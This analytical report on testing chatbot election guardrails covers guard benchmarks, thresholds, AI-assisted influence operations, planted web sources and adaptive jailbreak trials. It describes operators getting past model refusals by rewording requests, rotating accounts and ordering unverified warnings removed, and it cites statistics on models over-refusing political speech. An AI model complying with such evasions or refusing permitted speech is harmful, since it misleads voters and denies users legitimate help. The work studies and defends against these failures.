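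Testers can avoid the dispute by using the product itself. CyberScoop describes a test by the States United Democracy Center in which users in six swing states asked the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search basic election questions. Some of the Google accounts had a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. The center found that, across nearly 1,000 answers, the tools directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

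### What did the guardrail contribute?

Even a test of the real product can't show how well its guardrail works, because the tester sees only the final answer. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests. The answering model refuses 940 and writes harmful drafts for the other 60, and the guardrail blocks 30 of those drafts. The product handles 97% of the requests correctly, but the guardrail's recall (the share of harmful drafts it blocks) is only 50%. If the model had refused 500 requests and the guardrail had blocked 470 of the 500 harmful drafts, the product would still have handled 97% correctly, but the guardrail's recall would have been 94%. The product's owner can tell these cases apart by recording every draft before the guardrail checks it.

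The problem is harder when several rules work together. Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, propose a Bayesian method for estimating what each one contributes. Their guardrails are instructions in the model's prompt, not separate guard models. Each instruction *i* has a probability *θᵢ* of being active, and the method starts from a neutral assumption centred on 0.5. It then tries different combinations and compares the model's decisions with those of experts, or with what actually happened:

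P(*θ* | correct decisions) ∝ P(*θ*) × 1/*D*(*θ*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A combination gains weight if it brings the model's distribution of decisions closer to the correct one. If an instruction's average *θᵢ* ends up well above 0.5, the method favours keeping it.

The researchers had GPT-4o judge résumés using seven instructions, one of them deliberately wrong. The method favoured an instruction describing what good résumés contain, which averaged 0.64, and rejected the wrong one, which averaged 0.35. An instruction listing general criteria scored 0.54 when tested with one other instruction, but 0.38 in a similar test that also included the best instruction, apparently because the two overlapped. Choosing instructions this way raised the F1 score from 65% to 71% for résumés and from 62% to 66% in a second task, predicting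 whether defendants would reoffend.

These gains are modest, and the individual estimates are very uncertain. The 94% interval for the favoured résumé instruction ran from about 0.25 to 1. The comparison also uses overall totals, so if experts would block 5% of answers, a guardrail that blocked the wrong 5% would match them perfectly. An owner still needs to check individual decisions.

The best-scoring version activated instructions at random for each case. This would be hard to defend for political speech, since two people could submit the same text and get different verdicts. Das Antar and colleagues also point out that the main challenge in political discourse is defining the target, because people disagree about it.

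### Benchmarks for guard models

General benchmarks test guard models on their own. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards including Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on 7,232 prompts from three public collections. Nvidia, which makes some of the guards, was a project partner, but Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

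The benchmark reports recall and specificity, the share of safe content that a guard allows (100% minus the false positive rate). One of the collections, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in dangerous requests, so a guard that reacts to those words does badly on it.

But the benchmark scored only users' prompts, not models' answers. The policy Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard covers hazards such as weapons, crime and hate, but not elections. A guard's rank on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it can check an answer about postal voting.

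The F1 score, the benchmark's main measure, also depends on how many violations a collection contains. The table shows how the score would change for a guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| Share of violations | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, as in XSTest | 94% | 92% |
| 7%, as in ToxicChat | 58% | 70% |
| 0.01%, as an example of live traffic | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The guard has the same error rates in all three rows. An owner should therefore look up recall and the false positive rate separately, then use them to calculate precision for the traffic the guard will check.

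### When violations are rare

Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers, 100 of which violate its election policy. A guardrail model with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would score very well on most tests. Here it would catch 95 violations and wrongly flag about 5,000 acceptable answers, so its precision would be 95/5,095, or 1.9%. Blocking every flagged answer would stop about 53 acceptable answers for each violation.

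Checking only election answers would make a guard much more precise. At the rates Anthropic found before the midterms, a million conversations would include 5,100 about elections and 20 violations. The same guard would have a precision of about 0.4% if it checked all million conversations. If it checked only the 5,100 about elections, it would catch 19 violations and wrongly flag about 25 conversations, for a precision of 43%.

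The real figure would probably be lower. Acceptable campaign messages resemble forbidden ones more than recipes do, so the guard's false positive rate should be higher on political conversations. The step that selects election conversations would also miss some of them.

Wrong answers about voting are far more common than deliberate misuse, so a guard of the same accuracy would raise fewer false alarms for each one it catches. At the 12% error rate ISD found for English answers, 1,000 answers would include 120 that are outdated or wrong. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 108 of them and wrongly flag 44 good answers, so about 71% of its flags would be correct. A guard could therefore be useful for checking facts even if it were nearly useless for finding rare misuse.

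### How much does a clean test prove?

Opus 4.7 made no mistakes on Anthropic's 300 harmful prompts. This rules out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 random trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%.

The same applies to the 300 legitimate prompts. A model that wrongly refused 0.5% of legitimate requests would have about a 22% chance of refusing none of them, but it would refuse 5,000 of every million such requests.

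If a safeguard has no failures in *n* trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Prompts that a company writes for a test may not resemble what people send, and near-copies add less information than new questions. For example, Anthropic's 600 web-search questions were about 200 prompts in three variations each. Random trials also can't account for people who deliberately look for a guardrail's failures.

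A guard's precision is easier to measure in live use than its recall. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged answers. But in the example with 100 violations, the five that the guard misses are released among about 995,000 acceptable answers. A random sample of 10,000 released answers would have only about a 5% chance of containing any of the five. To estimate recall, the owner would need to plant known violations or review more of the answers that scored just below the threshold. Random checks work much better for common errors such as outdated deadlines.

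### Blocking legitimate political speech

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measures the opposite mistake, in which a model refuses speech it should allow. In March 2026, the Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about social media content, asked ten commercial models for flyers, poems and opinions about leaders and institutions in ten countries and territories. It collected 13,524 answers.

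The models refused to write critical flyers and satirical poems 14% of the time for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. They refused 34% of the time for Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the users were outside all of these places.

The averages hide large differences between models.

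| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally but still refused nearly a quarter of the requests. A guardrail can therefore treat groups equally and still block far too many requests.

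Restrictive laws may not have caused the difference. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, with Anthropic's models refusing most often. The Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be the training data, deliberate restrictions or a combination of factors. The models' explanations for refusing are unreliable. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but those models then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

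The comparison is also less reliable than it looks from the number of answers. The flyer and poem results come from two request templates, with five repetitions of each request and only five places in each group. Choosing different places could have changed the averages noticeably.

The Board switched off the cloud providers' content filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. An output guardrail could block more answers without being able to undo these refusals, because the model would not have written an answer for it to release. An owner who wants to reduce over-blocking therefore has to test the answering model as well as the guardrail.

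### Do the mistakes favour one party?

There is less evidence about whether guards make more mistakes with one party than another. Anthropic gives Claude prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and compares the responses. It marks a model down if, for example, it defends one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. But this test measures how evenly the models respond, not how often a guard wrongly blocks each side.

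Outside research doesn't settle the matter either. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign. The researchers found the models "sensitive to steering", which makes a single measurement of political slant hard to trust. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers studying voters' use of AI said it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

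An owner could test a guard for partisan imbalance with pairs of acceptable drafts that differ only in the party they support. A test with a few hundred drafts could easily miss an imbalance that affects thousands of users. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of one party's drafts and 2% of the other's, testers need about 2,300 drafts per party for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though closely matching the pairs might reduce this number.

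A fair test of whether the guard favors one side compares how often it blocks acceptable drafts from each side. Comparing all blocked drafts would be misleading, because one side's drafts may contain more false claims, as they did in the persuasion experiments. People have to decide which drafts are acceptable, and reviewers who share the guard's bias might not notice that it treats one side worse.

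### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the guard's score *p* is an accurate probability that an answer violates the policy. A missed violation costs *M*, and a wrongly blocked answer costs *B*. Releasing the answer then has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. The guardrail should block the answer if:

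*p* > *B*/(*B* + *M*)

If missing a violation is as bad as wrongly blocking an answer, the guardrail should block answers that are more than 50% likely to be violations. If a missed violation is as bad as 49 wrong blocks, the threshold drops to 2%.

The formula works only if the scores are accurate, so the owner should check that about 2% of the answers scoring 0.02 are violations. If they aren't, the owner can compare the results of different settings instead. Suppose a strict setting has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, and a looser one has 80% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. With 100 violations in a million answers, the strict setting catches 15 more violations and blocks about 4,500 more acceptable answers. The strict setting is better only if missing one violation does more harm than wrongly blocking 300 acceptable answers.

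Missing a false voting deadline could well do more harm than blocking a correct one, especially if the guardrail replaces a blocked answer with a link to the official page. This is much less plausible for a campaign speech that might be slightly too partisan. Artificial Analysis recommends leaning towards permissive guards for consumer chat and restrictive ones for safety-critical systems. An election chatbot does both kinds of work, so it should have a low threshold for blocking claims about how to vote and a high one for blocking political argument.

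A flag also does less harm if it leads to a second check instead of a block. Suppose the roughly 5,100 answers that the strict setting flags go to a slower guard with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. If the two guards' errors are independent, the second would block about 86 violations and 100 acceptable answers, raising precision from 1.9% to 46%.

The harm from wrongly allowing or blocking an answer can change during a campaign. The day before the vote, nobody has time to correct a false deadline, but a voter whose question goes unanswered also has less time to look elsewhere. Both mistakes become more harmful, so the threshold for blocking answers should change only if the harm from one grows proportionally more than the harm from the other.

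## What does a guardrail miss when it sees one answer at a time?

A guardrail that judged every answer correctly would still miss some kinds of election influence. A deceptive campaign can consist of answers that are each acceptable, and effects too small to block in one answer can add up over many. An honest user can also receive a falsehood that someone planted where the answering model would find it. The campaigns and planted sources below are real cases, while the work on accumulating effects is theoretical.

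### Campaigns built from acceptable answers

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a campaign about electricity prices. Its operators asked ChatGPT for comments arguing that data centres were raising the cost of power and that ordinary households would pay. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the comments on X, next to links to real news stories. Many people sincerely hold this view, and the deception was about who was speaking, so nothing in a single comment would justify a guard blocking it.

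Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. The table covers five of the nine.

| Operator | What Claude supplied | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Original and rewritten articles; the network published at least 8,913 in about 20 languages | Continuing investigations in the region | Category Two, with little engagement |
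| Turkish technology firm working on Malaysian politics | Software to run about 1,000 fake X accounts and target voters in all 222 constituencies | Internal detection | Category Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Internal investigation | Category Three |
| Russian-speaking operator at a Central African radio station | Scripts, posts, briefings and staff contracts | A tip from the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner | Category Four, with daily broadcasts |
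| People producing content for Russian state media | Articles, headlines and captions | Internal detection | From about 2,000 views for one post to a live broadcast |

Judging single answers better could have stopped part of this work. The Bangladeshi operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", requested invented stories in fixed batches. Claude also refused some requests, such as one to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

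But much of the work looked like ordinary editing. The French agency had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Either version could have come from a partisan newspaper. Only someone who saw both versions and knew that the same customer had ordered them could tell that the supposedly independent newsrooms were a front.

The Iranian operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) would have been even harder to catch from its text. The operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles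 in roughly a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026.

In what Ahmed calls fabricated news stories, the most clearly fabricated part was the authors. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* found one article, about Israeli politics, headlined "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent". An honest commentator could have asked for the same edits and covering letter.

Information from outside the conversation helps in such a case. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the seven names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. A company that checked its users' requests for names from Meta's case would have had a lead that no single article could provide.

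Operators also reveal themselves through work other than publishing. OpenAI's October report covers a Russian operation in Latin America whose members mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught" (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). Investigators can learn a great deal from progress reports, though there is no reason for an output guardrail to block them.

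OpenAI rated the Iranian operation's reach at four out of six. One outlet that published its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, though a follower count doesn't show how many people read an article or changed their minds. Some placements required no editor's approval. For example, one fake author posted on Daily Kos, an American news site, in a community section where anyone can publish. The operation's social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

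In both companies' cases, campaigns reached more people through established media than through fake accounts. The number of answers a model supplies is therefore a poor measure of an operation's effect. The French agency's thousands of articles seem to have reached almost nobody, while one script for a radio station could reach a real audience.

These cases don't show that most AI-assisted campaigns fail. Companies can report only the operations they catch, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones. More careful operators may have gone unnoticed.

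### Small effects that add up

A forecasting guard can also miss a harm that grows gradually. Suppose a harm *H* starts at 1% and each answer adds 0.004 to its log-odds. With a threshold *α* of 0.3, every answer easily passes the log-odds rule. If the effects add up, the risk grows as follows.

| Answers released | Total added to the log-odds | Risk of *H* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 1.004% |
| 75 | 0.3 | 1.35% |
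| 500 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 35.5% |

After 75 answers, the total effect has reached the amount the rule forbids in a single answer, but the rule still allows the 76th.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, *A*, for the whole deployment, which they also use to define a dangerous predictor:

logit P(*H* | guarded system) − logit P(*H* | every answer withheld) ≤ *A*

If *A* were 1, the 500 answers would together raise the log-odds by twice the permitted amount, even though each passed the guardrail. As the paper acknowledges, answers that each stay within *α* can still exceed *A* in total.

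Telling the guard about earlier answers doesn't solve this by itself. After 500 releases, the risk is 6.9% whether or not the system withholds the next answer. The baseline now includes the harm from those releases, and the 501st answer still adds only 0.004.

The rule can even miss an effect completely. Suppose the 200 messages to undecided voters create a convincing false impression of public support only if at least 150 go out. The rule judges each message by what would change if the system withheld it and treated all the others as before. If the other 199 will go out anyway, withholding one changes nothing, so *Δ* is zero for every message and the guardrail releases all 200. Comparing the effect of sending all 200 messages with that of sending none would reveal the problem.

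The effects of different answers can also overlap. If 500 answers reach the same ten people, the last few probably add much less than the first. An owner can't derive a limit per answer from the limit for the deployment without knowing how the effects combine, and nobody knows how they combine for voters.

Suppose they do add, and the owner sets *A* at 0.3. Dividing *A* equally among 500 answers allows 0.0006 for each, so the guardrail would withhold every answer in the example. With a million answers, the limit for each would be 0.0000003, and no forecast of voter behaviour is nearly that precise.

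Bengio and colleagues also mention a running budget, from which the software would subtract each answer's predicted effect. It would start withholding answers when the budget ran out, in this case after 75 answers. The next user would then get a refusal because of what other users had asked. Someone who wanted to silence the chatbot before an election could use up the budget on purpose. Resetting the budget regularly would restore service, but would also let the total effect grow again. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such schemes to future work.

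### Falsehoods planted in the sources

In the cases so far, the harm comes from the user or from many answers adding up. But chatbots also search the web, and other people can write pages for them to find.

CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites with names such as "Peach State Bulletin". VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, first found 37 sites in six US states and later traced the network to at least 14 states and 460 pages. Each state usually had five or six sites, which cited one another.

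The pages repeat sentences such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, changing the political issue each time, so that a chatbot looking for an answer to almost any question about the race finds a direct match. The sites were also set up to admit the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, which many news sites block.

VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search tool, cited one of the sites as its first source for an answer. This shows that the method can work, but one citation is weak evidence that the network changed many answers, and it doesn't show whether the network affected votes. The firm has not attributed the network to anyone.

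A guard could check such an answer and find nothing wrong. Some guardrails, such as SAFESHIELD, test whether a response is faithful to the documents the system retrieved, and an answer that accurately repeats a planted page is faithful. A guard that searched for confirmation might find it on the other sites in the network. The claim that a candidate is stronger on housing wouldn't contradict any official page, because it is an opinion.

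The false video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, had a more visible effect. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, and in it a man claiming to be a former student accused Talarico of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a network analysis company, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

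The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. Brandt attributes this partly to a "data void", a period when a new claim is circulating but reliable sources haven't yet covered it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) exposed the video as fake on 21 October, and the man whose identity it used said he was not the person shown. Some of the chatbots' answers may predate any such rebuttal.

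Checking that an answer is literally true is not enough here. Once the video was online, it was true that someone had accused Talarico. A guard could approve an answer that reported the accusation and leave the user with a false belief about him. To prevent this, the policy would have to require the answer to include where the accusation came from and whether anyone had confirmed it.

Chatbots often do better than this. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But Full Fact found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about them, so filling a data void doesn't always correct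 the answers.

### Checking the whole conversation

The simplest improvement is to give the guard the whole conversation so far. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The final article would look like ordinary news on its own, but a guard with the earlier turns could see that Claude had warned the user.

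Some harmful plans also emerge only over several turns, as in Anthropic's simulated influence operations. Operators can hide such a plan by rewording their requests. When Claude flagged political bias in a scoring system for the Central African radio station's staff, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes more computing than checking each exchange alone. If a conversation has 20 exchanges of 500 tokens each, checking them separately takes 10,000 tokens, while rereading the conversation so far at every turn takes 105,000. The guardrail could instead check each exchange alone and reread the whole conversation every fifth turn, which takes 35,000 tokens, but it might then release up to four more messages before detecting the plan.

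Checking the whole conversation reduces privacy fairly little as long as only software reads it, because the answering model has to process it anyway. Mistakes also do limited harm. A teacher who discusses propaganda techniques and then asks for a sample speech might be wrongly refused, but would keep their account.

The main weakness is that the user can start a new conversation. Anthropic found files of instructions that operators had reused almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. Each session could look like a new request from someone with unusually detailed instructions.

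### Histories and patterns across accounts

An account's history can connect these sessions. It could show that one customer had ordered articles for 70 newspapers, or had repeatedly asked for comments written as if by different residents. The three Iranian state-aligned operations in Anthropic's report used VPNs to hide where they were connecting from, but their operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation.

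The company has to keep this evidence in order to use it. A record of what millions of people have asked about candidates, abortion or immigration would interest hackers and governments, and users who know about it may avoid political questions. The company could reduce the risk by storing counts instead of text, such as the number of times an account has requested posts in someone else's name, and deleting the counts after a few weeks. But a slow campaign would then be harder to detect, and an investigator would have less evidence to clear an innocent user.

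Operators can also spread the work across accounts. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The 1,500 headlines that Anthropic counted make 100 batches of 15, or three or four batches per account if the operator divided them evenly. A limit on suspicious requests per account would have to be very strict to stop this.

Patterns across accounts are more revealing. Accounts may share instructions, payment details or an unusual output format. The French agency's sites ran on shared hosting and published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Much of this evidence was on the public web, so collecting it didn't require reading more private conversations.

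Cooperation between companies helps for the same reason. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes how OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation after reviewing clues in a Meta report. Sharing the addresses of fake sites raises few privacy problems, far fewer than sharing users' conversations would.

However, honest groups can show similar patterns. If 200 volunteers paste their campaign's official instructions into a chatbot, they will produce similar messages from separate accounts in the same week. A class of students with the same assignment might do the same. Using a VPN is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, because some people use VPNs to escape censorship.

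Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent users. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 500 of which belong to influence operations. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 450 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Suspending them all would shut out about 22 innocent users for every guilty one. Reviewing each flagged account for 20 minutes would take almost 3,500 hours.

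The real error rates are unknown. The companies' case studies describe only operations they have confirmed, so they don't show how often an investigation leads to a wrongful ban. A suspension does more harm than a blocked answer because the user loses access for every purpose, perhaps in the last week of a campaign. It would be reasonable to limit bulk political requests while a person reviews the account, to suspend the account only if there is evidence of deception, and to give the suspended user an explanation and a quick appeal.

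Review takes time, and the operators keep publishing in the meantime. The Iranian articles had been appearing for more than a year when OpenAI announced its bans. Anthropic points out that it can sometimes see a campaign while the operators are still building it, and that it stopped several before they found an audience. This gives it an advantage over investigators at social media companies, though some of the campaigns it stopped would probably have failed anyway.

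Bans also seldom stop determined operators. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the Russian operation returned a year later and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a probably Iranian operation that came back after a ban and generated batches of comments for accounts posing as local residents. Bans still help somewhat, because each return takes the operators some time and gives investigators another chance to recognise them.

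### Checking the sources

Account monitoring can't protect an honest user from a planted page, because that user has done nothing unusual. The guardrail has to examine the evidence behind the answer instead.

When Google's AI Overview repeated the claim about Talarico, the pages it cited did not mention the matter. A guardrail could have caught this with a simple check that compared each claim with its cited pages, without deciding whether the accusation was true.

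The guard could run a second check on whether the sources are independent. Five sites that share an owner and cite one another should count as one source. The guard could look at when each site first appeared, who runs it, and whether anyone outside the group has confirmed its claims. The guard's owners could keep records on sites that chatbots cite often, so that most checks would add little delay. A new site or a breaking story would still need a search while the user waits.

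Source checks are much better for privacy because they don't require any record of the user, and they don't lead to suspensions. Their mistakes harm publishers instead of users. A genuine local newspaper that opened last month may look like a planted site because it has few links and no reputation. A true allegation may also have only one source on its first day, so requiring confirmation by a major news organisation would help a candidate with something to hide.

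Brandt recommends that chatbots tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced. For the Talarico question, a chatbot could have said that an anonymous account had posted a video, that no reliable source had confirmed it, and that the speaker's identity was uncertain. This would be better than a refusal, which might lead a curious voter back to the video.

### Models that people run themselves

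None of the account checks work when someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly available, and runs it on their own computer. The user can remove any guard model that comes with it. No company has a record of the conversations or an account to suspend, so the developer cannot cut off the user's access even if an outside investigator reports misuse.

Operators don't need the most capable model. In the *Science* persuasion experiments, a small open Llama model that selected its most promising drafts was as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Polishing an article or writing a pitch to an editor isn't especially demanding either. Strict monitoring by commercial services may therefore push some operators towards open models. So far, though, Iranian and Russian operators have gone to the trouble of using VPNs to reach Claude and ChatGPT, which suggests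 that they still see some advantage in commercial services.

Others can still interrupt a campaign after the model has written the text. Social media companies can look for accounts created in the same weeks, and hosting companies can link supposedly separate websites. An editor can ask an unknown journalist for a video call. Chatbots can check a planted page's sources without knowing which model wrote it.

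Private messages leave much less evidence. If someone uses an open model to write 200 deceptive emails and sends them one at a time from ordinary accounts, the email providers may see nothing unusual. Detection then depends mostly on the recipients, who have each seen only one message.

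## How should a guardrail be tested against people who adapt to it?

People running real influence operations rephrased requests that Claude had refused, rotated accounts and came back after bans. A test that sends each prompt once and counts the refusals doesn't measure how well a guardrail withstands these tactics. An adaptive test gives people a goal, such as obtaining fifty comments written as if by invented residents, and lets them keep trying until they succeed or run out of time. The best-documented tests of this kind concern weapons and hacking. No public equivalent appears to exist for an election guardrail, so applying the same methods to elections involves some guesswork.

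### Why a fixed set of prompts overstates protection

If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of getting past the guardrail, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Claude Opus 4.7 failed about 6% of the time in Anthropic's simulated influence operations. At that rate, someone who started 12 conversations would have a 52% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so repeating it probably works less well than the formula suggests. But a determined user changes the request, and each refusal gives them some information about where the limit is. They also need only a few successes, since one invented news story can reach thousands of readers.

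Adaptive testers have defeated many published defences. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports finding a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested by the time of its Frontier AI Trends Report.

### Two guardrails with the same score

Suppose two election guardrails each block 98% of 1,000 forbidden requests in a fixed test. Guardrail A shows the user exactly which part of the draft broke which rule, while Guardrail B gives a general refusal and a link to the policy.

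A tester's first attempt has a 2% chance of success against either A or B. Against A, the tester learns enough from each refusal to raise the chance by two percentage points on the next attempt, to 4%, then 6%, and so on. Against B, the chance stays at 2%. Each attempt takes six minutes. In the last column of the table, an account is also suspended after ten blocked attempts, and the tester is assumed to need four hours to set up a new one.

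| | Score on fixed prompts | Average attempts to first success | Average time | Average time with suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 98% | 8.5 | 51 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Guardrail B | 98% | 50 | 5 hours | 23 hours |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, all four versions get the same score on a fixed test, but the strongest takes about 27 times as long to defeat as the weakest.

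An honest volunteer needs to know why the guardrail blocked a message in order to fix it, and a vague refusal makes a wrongful block harder to challenge. The guardrail's owner could explain the first few refusals in full and send people who keep triggering it to a human reviewer.

### Setting up the test

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, who might try it, and what they are assuming. They should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence about them, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

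For elections, the requirement has to be much more specific than "prevent election interference", so that a test can show when a guardrail fails to meet it. For example, the requirement for Alder County might be that a person with $5,000 and ordinary computer skills must not be able to obtain 1,000 ready-to-post comments from invented residents in under 40 hours of work.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a test for a hypothetical developer worried about large-scale harm. They assume the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. The testers should be better than this attacker at getting past safeguards and have at least the same resources and information. For example, if the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, the testers should see it too.

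Pay matters because testers who are bored or have a conflict of interest make a guardrail look stronger than it is. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for defeating the safeguards, and dropping those who do much worse than the others. Members of the public would earn money only when they succeed. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, because they would then profit from a result that lets the product launch.

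A lone novice is too weak an opponent for an election test, because the operators that Anthropic caught included an advertising agency and a technology firm, with staff, budgets and months to work. The guardrail's owner could set separate requirements for a volunteer acting alone and for a professional firm, and recruit different testers for each.

The testers should face the whole deployed system, including account limits and monitoring. But a tester whose account is suspended every hour learns little about the guard model, so Clymer and colleagues split the test in two. In the main part, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and that time determines the size of the penalty.

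*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that current evaluations mostly examine safeguards around the model rather than other measures, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It also recommends reporting separate results for each major way of reaching a model, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. Separate results would help with the recurring dispute over election tests run through developer interfaces.

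Everyone also has to agree on what counts as success before the test begins. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Written criteria would have given outsiders some way to judge the claim.

Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards). This suits technical instructions fairly well, but a grade of 0.5 is harder to interpret for a deceptive comment, because a comment half as well written may deceive just as many people.

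### Anthropic's public trials

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from large adaptive trials. It tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mainly against help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers the first two trials in the table, and Anthropic described the third in 2026.

| Trial | Effort | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bug bounty on a prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | One method that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | Nobody succeeded |
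| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours in seven days | Detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons | Four people got all eight answers, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Tests of the successor system | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One method that works on eight forbidden questions | One serious vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak |

Anthropic's 2026 summary places the universal jailbreak in the bug bounty, but its more detailed 2025 account places it in the public demo.

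The prototype behind the first result also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, which makes that result less impressive. Anthropic then built a cheaper version with far fewer false positives. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

No one got past all eight questions in the first five days of the public demo. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them used a method that Anthropic considered borderline, because it needed parts of an answer supplied in advance and considerable changes between questions. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. It had announced the prizes only on the third day, so people who joined at the start may have had little reason to persist.

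Total hours are a poor guide to how long one attacker would need. The demo's participants spent about 11 hours each on average, and many were probably repeating one another's failures. A skilled person who began with the right idea might have needed much less time. The totals are also approximate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the accompanying research paper, estimates that the bug bounty took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and notes that people may have overstated their hours.

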